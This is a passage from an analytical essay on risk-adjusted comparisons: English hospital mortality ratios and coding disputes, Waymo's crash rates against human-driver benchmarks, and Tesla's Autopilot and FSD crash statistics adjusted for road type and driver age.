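Aylin, Bottle and Jarman of the Dr Foster Unit replied within weeks in *Monitoring mortality* (2009). They agreed that poor coding affects the ratios but said the size of the effect is what matters. They called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial, and recalculated the 2007/08 ratios without adjusting for comorbidity to measure the effect on real hospitals.

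Recalculating the ratios without comorbidity is a sensible check for bias, since a variable that hardly changes them can't bias them much. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, leaving out comorbidity changes the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16 per cent of trusts. In an online response to *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Bottle and his co-authors wrote that coding has a smaller effect in any given year than critics suspect, with occasional exceptions. They added that it doesn't matter for a screening tool whether a ratio is 118 or 122.

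That may be true of 118 and 122, but not of trusts close to a threshold, and 16 per cent of about 150 trusts is about 24. Comorbidity is also just one of the two disputed variables. Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Developing a summary hospital mortality index*, tested the effect of adding both comorbidity and type of admission to a model with only age and sex. The ratio rose by at least 5 per cent for about 12 hospitals and fell by at least 5 per cent for about 23. Some of these changes are presumably the correction that adjustment is meant to make, but nobody knows how much of the rest is bias.

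Coding can matter more when one hospital's ratio is followed over time. Mid Staffordshire's ratio peaked at 138 in the first quarter of 2006 and then fell steadily, even though its crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Bottle and colleagues show that the ratio fell at first because expected deaths went up. The average comorbidity score of the trust's patients rose from 2.8 in 2006/07 to 4.7 in 2008/09, and the researchers think a real change in the patients is unlikely to explain the rise. Observed deaths fell sharply only from the second quarter of 2008, after the Commission had begun its investigation. The researchers consider even that fall too large and sudden for better care to be the only cause.

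A trust that records more illnesses may be correcting an earlier omission, so none of this proves that Mid Staffordshire manipulated its figures. But trusts have a clear incentive to do so. Lilford and Pronovost argue that people will take the quickest way to escape stigma, and it is quicker to change how staff record risk than how they treat patients. Palliative care coding shows how much room trusts have to change their recording. CHKS (2011), a company that analyses hospital data, found that use of the code ranged from under 2 per cent to 39 per cent between trusts in 2010/11, but could not say what the correct level would be.

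A hospital's standardised mortality ratio can rise because more patients died or because the model expected fewer deaths. Plotting observed and expected deaths separately is a simple way to see which happened. Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did this in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* for a trust in Shropshire whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118.

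### How many deaths better care could prevent

Even with perfect patient records, a high ratio would be weak evidence of poor care if most hospital deaths were unavoidable. Lilford and Pronovost cite a study of American hospitals in which 0.25 per cent of admissions ended in an avoidable death. With an overall death rate of about 5 per cent, that makes one death in 20 avoidable. An average hospital that prevented all of them would lower its ratio only from 100 to 95. A hospital would need about nine times the usual number of avoidable deaths for poor care alone to raise its ratio to 140.

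*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* cites a model by Girling and colleagues that makes this argument precise. The model sets an upper limit on how much of the variation in hospitals' ratios preventable deaths can explain:

maximum share of variation = (p × v)² / ((1 − R²) × m²)

Here p is the share of deaths that are preventable. The spread in the preventable death rate between hospitals is v, and the spread in the overall death rate is m, each expressed as a standard deviation divided by the mean. R² is the share of the variation in overall death rates that case-mix explains. The model's main estimates are p = 0.06, v = 0.4, m = 0.2 and R² = 0.8, which give

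(0.06 × 0.4)² / (0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.072

Preventable deaths explain at most about 7 per cent of the variation in hospitals' ratios, or 8 per cent under a slightly different assumption. If a regulator investigated the 2.5 per cent of hospitals with the highest ratios, no more than 9 per cent of those it picked would be among the worst 2.5 per cent for preventable deaths. It would miss at least 91 per cent of the worst hospitals.

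Of these numbers, v is the least certain, because no study had directly measured how much preventable death rates differ between hospitals. The value of 0.4 comes from research on preventable harm in general, and it already implies that the preventable death rate is four times as high at the 95th percentile of hospitals as at the 5th. For 30 per cent of the alarms to be correct, either v would have to be 1.0 or about 15 per cent of deaths would have to be preventable.

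The Keogh review recommended directly checking the relationship between hospitals' mortality ratios and avoidable deaths, and Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues did so in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015). They chose 34 trusts from across the range of ratios and randomly sampled 100 deaths from each. Experienced doctors with no connection to the trust read the case notes and judged whether each death had probably been avoidable, meaning there was a more than 50 per cent chance that it could have been avoided. They judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths avoidable, or 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3).

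A ratio 10 points higher went with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths that were avoidable, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.7. If 3.6 per cent of deaths were avoidable at a trust with a ratio of 105, and avoidable deaths alone raised the ratio to 115, their share would rise to about 12 per cent, an increase of more than 8 points. An increase of 0.3 points would mean that fewer than one in ten of the extra deaths were avoidable, and an increase of 0.7 points would mean that slightly more than one in ten were.

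These judgements are imprecise. When two doctors reviewed the same case, their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the doctors missed half of the avoidable deaths everywhere, the true increase would be about twice as large but still small. Some reviewers may also have known a trust's reputation or looked up its ratio, which Hogan and colleagues note would have made the association look stronger than it was.

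Earlier research had given mixed results. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in a review of research on whether hospitals with high adjusted death rates give worse care, collected 51 comparisons from 36 studies. Better care was associated with lower adjusted mortality in 26 of them and with higher adjusted mortality in 9, and the other 16 showed no correlation. The expected association was nearly three times as common as the reverse, so there is probably some relationship, but it is too weak to judge an individual hospital by.

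Lilford and Pronovost accept that death rates can reveal poor practice in procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, such as heart surgery, where a larger share of deaths is preventable. For everything else, they would rather check whether staff follow good practice. If a check finds that staff aren't giving anticoagulants before hip replacements, for example, the hospital knows what to fix.

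### The ratio as a screening test

Defenders of the ratio say that they never meant it as a verdict. Bottle and colleagues describe it as a screening tool, to use alongside infection rates, patient surveys and other measures. A hospital with a high ratio should first check its data, then look at separate diagnoses and, if necessary, review case notes. They point out that Mid Staffordshire and another trust, Basildon and Thurrock, both had high ratios when the regulator investigated them and found substandard care. The official ratings had missed the problems at Mid Staffordshire. (Dr Foster Intelligence was the Unit's main funder, as Bottle and colleagues declare.)

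Lilford and Pronovost agree that unusual death rates deserve a closer look, but they argue that a public investigation is itself a punishment, and that inspectors who arrive expecting to find faults will usually find some. Mid Staffordshire was not an outlier in the national survey of patients. They don't claim that it was blameless, but they say other hospitals might have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny.

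Two bad hospitals with high ratios can't settle this, because nobody had examined hospitals with ordinary ratios as closely. The closest available comparison is Hogan and colleagues' study, which found nearly as many avoidable deaths at hospitals with low ratios as at those with high ones. But it measured only deaths, so it could have missed serious neglect that killed few patients.

How much the false alarm rate matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If 9 per cent of the alarms are correct, a hospital with a very high ratio is still more than three times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be among the worst 2.5 per cent. That could justify an inexpensive check of records and a sample of case notes, but it is a poor reason to accuse a hospital in public.

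A screening test also has to flag a manageable number of cases. In 2008/09, 59 of 149 English trusts had mortality ratios outside control limits that only 0.2 per cent of average hospitals should cross by chance. Bottle and colleagues acknowledge that the chart of these ratios can't show whether the extra variation comes from differences in care or something else.

Whether a hospital's death rate looks high can depend on who calculates it. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) compares the results from four companies that Massachusetts officials gave identical data on 2,528,624 hospital discharges. For 2006, 28 hospitals had higher mortality than expected by one of the methods, and 12 of these had lower mortality than expected by at least one other. The companies disagreed partly because they measured different groups of patients.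 According to NEJM Clinician, the share of discharges that each method covered ranged from 28 to 95 per cent. A hospital could do well with one group and badly with another, but someone who saw only one company's result could not see that difference.

### The NHS indicator in 2025 and 2026

The health service responded to the dispute by introducing a new ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), in October 2011. Unlike the Dr Foster ratio, it covers nearly all admissions and includes deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so a trust can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home. It also makes no adjustment for palliative care.

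It still adjusts for comorbidity and type of admission, the two variables that Mohammed and colleagues had called unsafe. Campbell and colleagues, who helped develop it, kept them because they improved the model, which explained 81 per cent of the variation in death rates between trusts. They could not test for the constant risk fallacy because they fitted a separate model for each diagnosis group, without a term for the hospital. They also widened the control limits to allow for unexplained variation between trusts, which makes alarms rarer but treats the usual amount of that variation as normal, whatever its cause.

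The NHS publishes the indicator every month (*Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), Deaths associated with hospitalisation*, 2025) and puts each trust into one of three bands. It has told readers not to rank trusts by their scores (WiredGov, *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated*, 2019). Trusts are still ranked on other measures, and the Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) finds key flaws in the design of the current NHS league tables.

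The August 2026 edition of *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* covers 118 trusts, about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths from April 2025 to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, 99 were within the expected range and eight had fewer. Five of the eleven had also been above the expected range a year earlier. Chance alone would have produced about one such repeat, so these trusts differ from the others in some lasting way, whether in their care, their patients or their coding.

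The NHS now states that the indicator "is not a measure of quality of care". It calls a high result a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation, and warns that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths. It also publishes figures on how thoroughly each trust codes its patients' diagnoses. The August edition names nine trusts with a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes.

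It also warns of a new labelling problem. Some trusts have started to record same-day emergency care in a different dataset, which the indicator doesn't use, and their ratios may rise as a result. This would happen if the patients no longer in the data had fewer deaths than the model predicted.

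## Waymo's crash rate against human drivers on the same streets

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, calculates its main safety figures in much the same way as the Dutch and English hospital ratios, with human drivers in place of the national average and parts of a city in place of diagnoses. Waymo reports that by the end of March 2026 its cars had travelled 220.6 million miles without a human driver and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figure excludes systems that a person supervises, such as Tesla's driver assistance.

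### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark is the number of crashes human drivers have per million miles. For the counties where it operates, Waymo takes the crashes from state databases of police reports and the miles from official traffic estimates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, to match the cars and roads in its own data.

The unit matters here as much as it does for chatbots. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts the crashes of its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number would make a driverless fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous,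 relative to human drivers, as it is.

The next step corrects for human drivers' crashes that are not reported to the police. A federal order requires driverless operators to report every crash with an alleged injury, whereas the US road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times the recorded one. The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82. The reduction is also 82 per cent for crashes in which an airbag inflates, where Waymo makes no such correction, so the correction does not explain the large difference.

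The last step adjusts for where in each county Waymo drives. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's miles there:

benchmark = Σ w_k m_k

Here w_k is the share of Waymo's miles in cell k, and m_k is the human crash rate in that cell. Multiplying the benchmark by Waymo's total miles gives the number of crashes expected at human rates. This is indirect standardization, because the reference rates come from human drivers and the weights come from Waymo's mileage.

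The adjustment is large because taxis spend much of their time in busy districts. Human drivers had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles across San Francisco county, and this rate rose 38 per cent, to 8.08, when Chen and colleagues weighted the cells by Waymo's miles. The rate of injury crashes rose 38 per cent in San Francisco, 34 per cent in Los Angeles and 19 per cent in Phoenix. The adjustment did not always raise the rate, and it made practically no difference for serious injuries in Los Angeles.

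The adjustment also changes over time. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 San Francisco miles in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the adjustment at first lowered the benchmark. It began to raise the benchmark as the service moved into the busy north-east. Without reweighting, a fleet that was as safe as before would have appeared to get worse because it had moved to more difficult streets.

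### Recomputing the 82 per cent

Readers can reproduce the overall result from the published figures for each city. The table shows injury crashes per million miles through March 2026.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 2.03 | 164 | 0.57 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 7.25 | 486 | 0.70 | 90% |
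| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 2.42 | 125 | 0.91 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 3.35 | 53 | 0.70 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 6.60 | 36 | 0.93 | 86% |
| All five | 220.6 | 3.91 | 864 | 0.71 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about 156 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 864, a ratio of 0.18. The standard error, √O / E, is about 1.4 percentage points. Chance could therefore plausibly move the overall reduction by about 3 points either way, but it can't explain the difference between Los Angeles and San Francisco.

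Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. San Francisco's reduction is the largest mainly because its human benchmark is so high. The city has 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 56 per cent of the expected crashes, so it counts for more than half of the overall result.

The mix of cities can distort a comparison between two companies. Two operators could both have Waymo's crash rate in every city and still report different overall reductions. One that drove half its miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles would report 67 per cent, and one that split its miles between San Francisco and Atlanta would report 88 per cent, although a passenger would be equally safe with either in any of the four cities. The same flaw gave two equally good Dutch hospitals scores of 136 and 61. Percentages for a single city are safer to compare, but even they depend on which neighbourhoods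 each company serves. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that driverless systems with different places and hours of driving need some alignment before anyone compares them.

Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in an earlier release covering about 170 million miles, and it is still 82 per cent in the data through June 2026, which cover 271.3 million miles. In the June data, Waymo gives an injury-crash rate of 0.67 against a benchmark of 3.77, with city reductions from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. The benchmark fell between the March and June data even though Waymo's miles shifted slightly towards cities with high crash rates. Applying the March city benchmarks to the June mix of cities would have given 3.96. The fall came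 mostly from San Francisco, whose benchmark went from 7.25 to 6.71. This could have happened because Waymo's cars moved into quieter areas or because the human crash data were updated.

### Matching the hours as well as the places

Waymo's cars also do more of their driving at night than human drivers do. In San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found that 40.5 per cent of Waymo's miles fell between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1 per cent of human miles. The published benchmark doesn't adjust for this difference, because the official mileage estimates for each road are annual averages.

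Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used traffic data from Inrix for four counties to compare human crash rates by time of day and day of week. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at two to nearly five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the kind of crash.

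That range already includes the effect of place, so it isn't in addition to the adjustment in the published benchmark. Against the fully matched benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77 to 88 per cent. This is close to the published result partly because raising the benchmark by another 15 per cent lowers a ratio of 0.18 only to 0.16.

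Matching the hours is also harder to interpret than matching the streets. Some of the extra risk at 2 am comes from darkness and other people's driving, which a driverless car also faces, but some comes from the human drivers in the benchmark being drunk or tired. The comparison is right if a driverless taxi at 2 am replaces an average driver at that hour, but the benchmark is too high if the taxi replaces a sober taxi driver.

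### An outside check

*Dynamic Benchmarks* and the time-of-day study were written entirely by Waymo employees. Their results are easy to check, though, because the crash counts come from federally required reports and anyone can download Waymo's miles for each cell of the map. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.

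Teoh and colleagues used a method that needs fewer assumptions about human drivers, though it relies more on judgement about Waymo's crashes. They read reports of 736 crashes from several operators and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles. Their crash rate per mile was 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers in police records, and their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes or reweight by area.

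The human average also weights each city by its human miles, so Los Angeles counts for much more than it does in Waymo's driving. Weighting the city rates by Waymo's miles instead lowers the 68 per cent to 67 and the 81 per cent to 79. The changes are small because human crash rates were fairly similar in Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two cities with most of the miles.

San Francisco is where the two approaches disagree. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with the 90 per cent fewer injury crashes that Waymo reports. Part of the gap arises because they counted milder crashes. For injury crashes alone their figures give a reduction of 76 per cent, based on only five Waymo crashes. The rest is mostly about what counts as San Francisco:

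| Human drivers used for comparison | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Reduction at Waymo's rate of 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, including Oakland (Teoh and colleagues) | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco County (Chen and colleagues) | 5.86 | 73% |
| The county, weighted by Waymo's miles (Chen and colleagues) | 8.08 | 81% |

The periods and some definitions differ, so the last two percentages are rough, but the boundary of the comparison area clearly matters more than the reweighting inside it. Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within the county in those years, so the county gives a better comparison with human drivers on the same streets. Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area reasonable because people drive all over it and official mileage figures exist for it. They also warn that the mileage estimates for San Francisco changed dramatically in 2024, possibly because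 of a data error.

Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage, so their check is not fully independent. No national rule requires operators to report their miles, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes them in enough detail. If Waymo overstated its miles, both sets of results would be too favourable.

### The RAVE checklist

Studies of driverless cars had used such different methods that researchers from Waymo, universities, insurers and safety institutes wrote a checklist of good practice, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Teoh and Kidd helped write it, as did several Waymo employees. The checklist has become a starting point for an international standard, which is still at an early stage.

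Its two most important requirements are that researchers count the same kinds of crash for Waymo and for human drivers, and that they match the driving, including the places, road types and conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a critique of how people use safety data about deployed AI, draws the same lesson from Waymo's early studies. Crashes per mile are a better measure than crash counts, but the comparison is still only as good as the benchmark.

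The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because miles per crash hides how large an improvement is. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

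### What the benchmark leaves unmatched

One gap in the comparison is weather, since Waymo suspends driving in the heaviest fog and rain and nobody has data on how many miles people drive in such conditions. Chen and colleagues note that these conditions are fairly rare where Waymo drives, but they find it hard to say how weather would change the benchmark. The comparison can also miss differences within a cell, because the mileage data for small local roads are poor and one cell can contain both a quiet street and a dangerous junction. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This is a good reason not to assume the same reduction elsewhere, though it doesn't undermine the comparison on those roads.

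A bigger question is which human drivers belong in the benchmark, which currently includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Noah Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that ratio holds for injury crashes on Waymo's streets, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 73 per cent lower than theirs. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

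Whether the human crash rate should include drunk drivers depends on what the comparison is for. A city that wants to know how many crashes the service prevents should include them, because a driverless car's inability to get drunk is one of its advantages, and removing that advantage from the estimate would be over-adjustment. A careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi home should compare its crash rate with that of careful drivers.

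Empty cars raise a similar problem because they have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' crashes, 31 were empty. Of those, 25 were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public as a whole but is irrelevant to a passenger. The reduction in airbag crashes is useful here because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. That reduction is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

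Empty trips also add miles to the denominator. If a third of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented figure), its 0.71 injury crashes per million miles would be 1.07 per million miles with a passenger. A rate per mile also doesn't measure whether the service adds traffic. Teoh and colleagues note that enough extra traffic could reduce or reverse the public benefit.

Deaths are still too rare to estimate separately. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles would produce roughly three at that rate. Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries, and reports a 95 per cent reduction in the combined category through June 2026.

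### Comparing crash types without mileage

Other operators don't publish usable mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates in the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which doesn't require mileage. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort operators' written reports into the crash types used in a federal sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 2021 to 2024.

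Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share involving no other road user, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to report. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The result for single-vehicle crashes is more secure. Jang checked the language model's output against other fields in the reports and found that it had identified every single-vehicle crash and wrongly included a few others, so the true share would be even lower. The reports had no field that could verify the turning crashes in the same way.

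Neither result shows whether driverless cars crash less often. Suppose 12 of every 100 human crashes involve a single vehicle, but only 4 of every 100 driverless crashes do. The driverless fleet could have about 70 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile and the same rate of other crashes, or the same rate of single-vehicle crashes and more than three times the rate of others. Mileage data are needed to tell which is true. For Waymo, which supplied 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison, those data favour the first kind of explanation. Its page shows 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes per mile than human drivers through June 2026, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

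The shares also depend on how researchers select the crashes. Companies often tow their own cars after minor damage, because a car with a broken sensor can't continue by itself. When Jang included every crash that led to a tow, an injury or an inflated airbag, crashes while reversing looked 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

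Jang also tried to approximate a crash rate by using rear-end crashes in place of mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that a car is hit from behind in proportion to how much it drives. The number of times it hits the car in front, divided by the number of times it is hit from behind, then indicates how dangerous its driving is. Human drivers score 1, since every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit. Driverless cars scored 0.12, so they were hit about eight times for every time they hit another car.

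Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues doubt that the method suits driverless cars, because the software controls all of the driving and may also affect how often other people hit the car. A car that brakes abruptly, for example, will be hit more often, which will make its score look too good. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data allow a rough check. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were themselves hit 40 per cent less often. The method would divide the 2 crashes in which Waymo's cars hit another car by the 13 in which they were hit, giving a score of 0.15, while the true ratio of Waymo's rate per mile to the human rate was 0.09. The method therefore understated Waymo's advantage, although with only 15 crashes the difference could easily be chance.

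## Tesla's driver-assistance crash rates, by road and by driver

Waymo's cars drive the whole trip, whereas a driver-assistance system runs only when the driver switches it on. Drivers tend to use it where driving is easy and take over where driving is hard, so the system can have a low crash rate without making anyone safer.

Tesla has two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot controls steering, braking and speed, and for years Tesla recommended it only for freeways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, also makes turns and drives on city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

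### Why Autopilot's miles were safer

Starting with the third quarter of 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average number of miles between crashes. InsideEVs' *Tesla Q2 Vehicle Safety Report Provides Updated Autopilot & Fire Data* gives the figures for the second quarter of 2019 as 3.27 million miles with Autopilot on, 2.19 million with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and 1.41 million with neither. Tesla compared these with a US average of one crash every 498,000 miles, which made Autopilot look more than six times as safe as ordinary driving.

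The US average was a poor comparison because it included many milder crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or other restraint deployed, which it said happens in nearly any crash above about 12 mph. Tesla also pointed out that police records miss many minor crashes.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids this problem. That quarter, Teslas had 30.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 45.7 with active safety features only, a reduction of 33 per cent. But freeways have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so cars crash less often per mile there, with or without Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated that 93 per cent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30 per cent of manual miles, and that cars crash 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads.

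We can use those three numbers to calculate the crash rates we would expect from road type alone. If the freeway crash rate is 1, the average is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 over Autopilot's roads and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 over the manual drivers' roads. A system with no effect on safety would therefore appear to prevent 37 per cent of crashes.

### Goodall's adjustment for roads

Tesla had published only overall rates, with no crash counts, mileage or breakdown by road, so Goodall had to estimate the strata from outside data. The shares of freeway driving came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded 323,384 miles in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. The ratio of 2.01 came from SHRP 2, a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. Goodall reweighted the SHRP 2 data to match the age distribution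 of licensed US drivers.

If a share p of a group's miles is on freeways and its overall crash rate is R, its freeway rate is

r = R / (p + 2.01 × (1 − p))

and its rate on other roads is 2.01 × r. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, which implies 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then applied these rates to the mix of roads in SHRP 2, where 28 per cent of miles were on freeways, and got 38.6. This is direct standardization, but with estimated stratum rates instead of observed ones.

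Goodall did this for 11 quarters, from July 2018 to March 2021. The table gives crashes per 100 million miles for three of those quarters and the average of all 11. "Manual" means driving with active safety features but without Autopilot.

| | Autopilot, reported | Manual, reported | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual, adjusted | Autopilot's adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 7% higher |
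| Q4 2019 | 32.6 | 47.6 | 52.6 | 48.3 | 9% higher |
| Q1 2020 | 21.4 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 51.0 | 32% lower |
| Average of 11 quarters | 27.6 | 48.7 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |

On average, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43 per cent to 10 per cent. It reversed in two of the 11 quarters, and in another quarter the two crash rates were almost equal. These reversals are less certain than the usual examples of Simpson's paradox because nobody had observed Autopilot's crash rate on each type of road. They may also be due to chance, which nobody outside Tesla can check without the crash counts.

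Autopilot's 10 per cent average advantage would also disappear if cars crashed 2.33 times as often off freeways as on them, instead of 2.01 times. Goodall's ratio covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, whereas Tesla counted only those in which a restraint deployed. SHRP 2 recorded airbag crashes about equally often per mile on both kinds of road, but only about nine in total, which is too few to use.

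Tesla's own later data suggest the opposite. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile off highways as on them, and 46 per cent of their miles were on highways. If Goodall's formula used those two figures, Autopilot would have had 14 per cent more crashes than manual driving. The years and the definitions of a highway differ, so I wouldn't treat this as evidence that Autopilot was dangerous, but it means its true advantage could easily have been zero.

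Goodall also assumed that the ratio of 2.01 was the same with and without Autopilot. The adjusted advantage is then 10 per cent for any mix of roads applied to both cases, so the method can't detect a system that helps on freeways but does harm elsewhere.

### Drivers' ages and the 2023 revision

Goodall then adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash the most, and they made up less than 1 per cent of the 424 Tesla owners in a 2018 survey, compared with 12 per cent of US licensed drivers. At SHRP 2's crash rates for each age group, drivers with the Tesla owners' mix of ages would have about 617 crashes per 100 million miles, and US licensed drivers would have about 685. Adjusting for age therefore raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11 per cent. This figure is approximate because the age groups are weighted by number of drivers, not by miles driven.

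The age adjustment matters for comparisons with the US average. It doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because both rates use the same owner ages. The survey data can't show whether older owners use Autopilot more or less than younger ones.

The choice of comparison group can matter as much as adjusting for roads. In January 2023 Tesla merged its two manual-driving categories, with and without active safety features, and revised all its past figures. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new versions over the same 11 quarters. Autopilot's crash rate hardly changed, but the manual rate used for comparison rose from 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles (with active safety features) to 71.3 (all manual driving). As a result, Autopilot's crude crash rate went from 43 per cent below the manual rate to 62 per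 cent below it.

Goodall could not explain Tesla's new crash rate for manual driving. It was close to the old rate for driving without active safety features, which implied that most manual miles were driven without them (86 per cent in one quarter). But automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, and an earlier study of cars at service departments found that 93 per cent of front crash prevention systems were on. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have used an unusual definition of "active safety features" or left out some data.

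### FSD's crash rates by type of road

In November 2025, Tesla launched a safety page for FSD with separate figures for highways and other roads. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports Tesla's main claims as seven times fewer major collisions overall and five times fewer off highways. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys.

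Tesla released much more detail in 2026 in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval. It gives miles and crashes separately for highways, arterials (main roads for through traffic), urban collectors (busier streets within a town) and local access roads. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. Manual driving here refers to manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

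| Road class | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual rate | FSD rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45.7% | 63.1% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% |
| Arterial | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 33.0% | 22.1% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% |
| Local access | 11.3% | 4.3% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% |
| All roads | | | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% |

FSD's crude collision rate is 61 per cent lower than the manual rate. Applying FSD's rates to the manual mix of roads gives 0.262 collisions per million miles, which is 48 per cent lower than the manual rate. Indirect standardization gives almost the same result: FSD had 382 major collisions, 49 per cent fewer than the approximately 752 expected at manual rates on FSD's mix of roads. The road mix therefore accounts for some of FSD's advantage, but much less than it did for Autopilot, because FSD's miles are less concentrated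 on highways. FSD's collision rate is not higher than the manual rate on any class of road.

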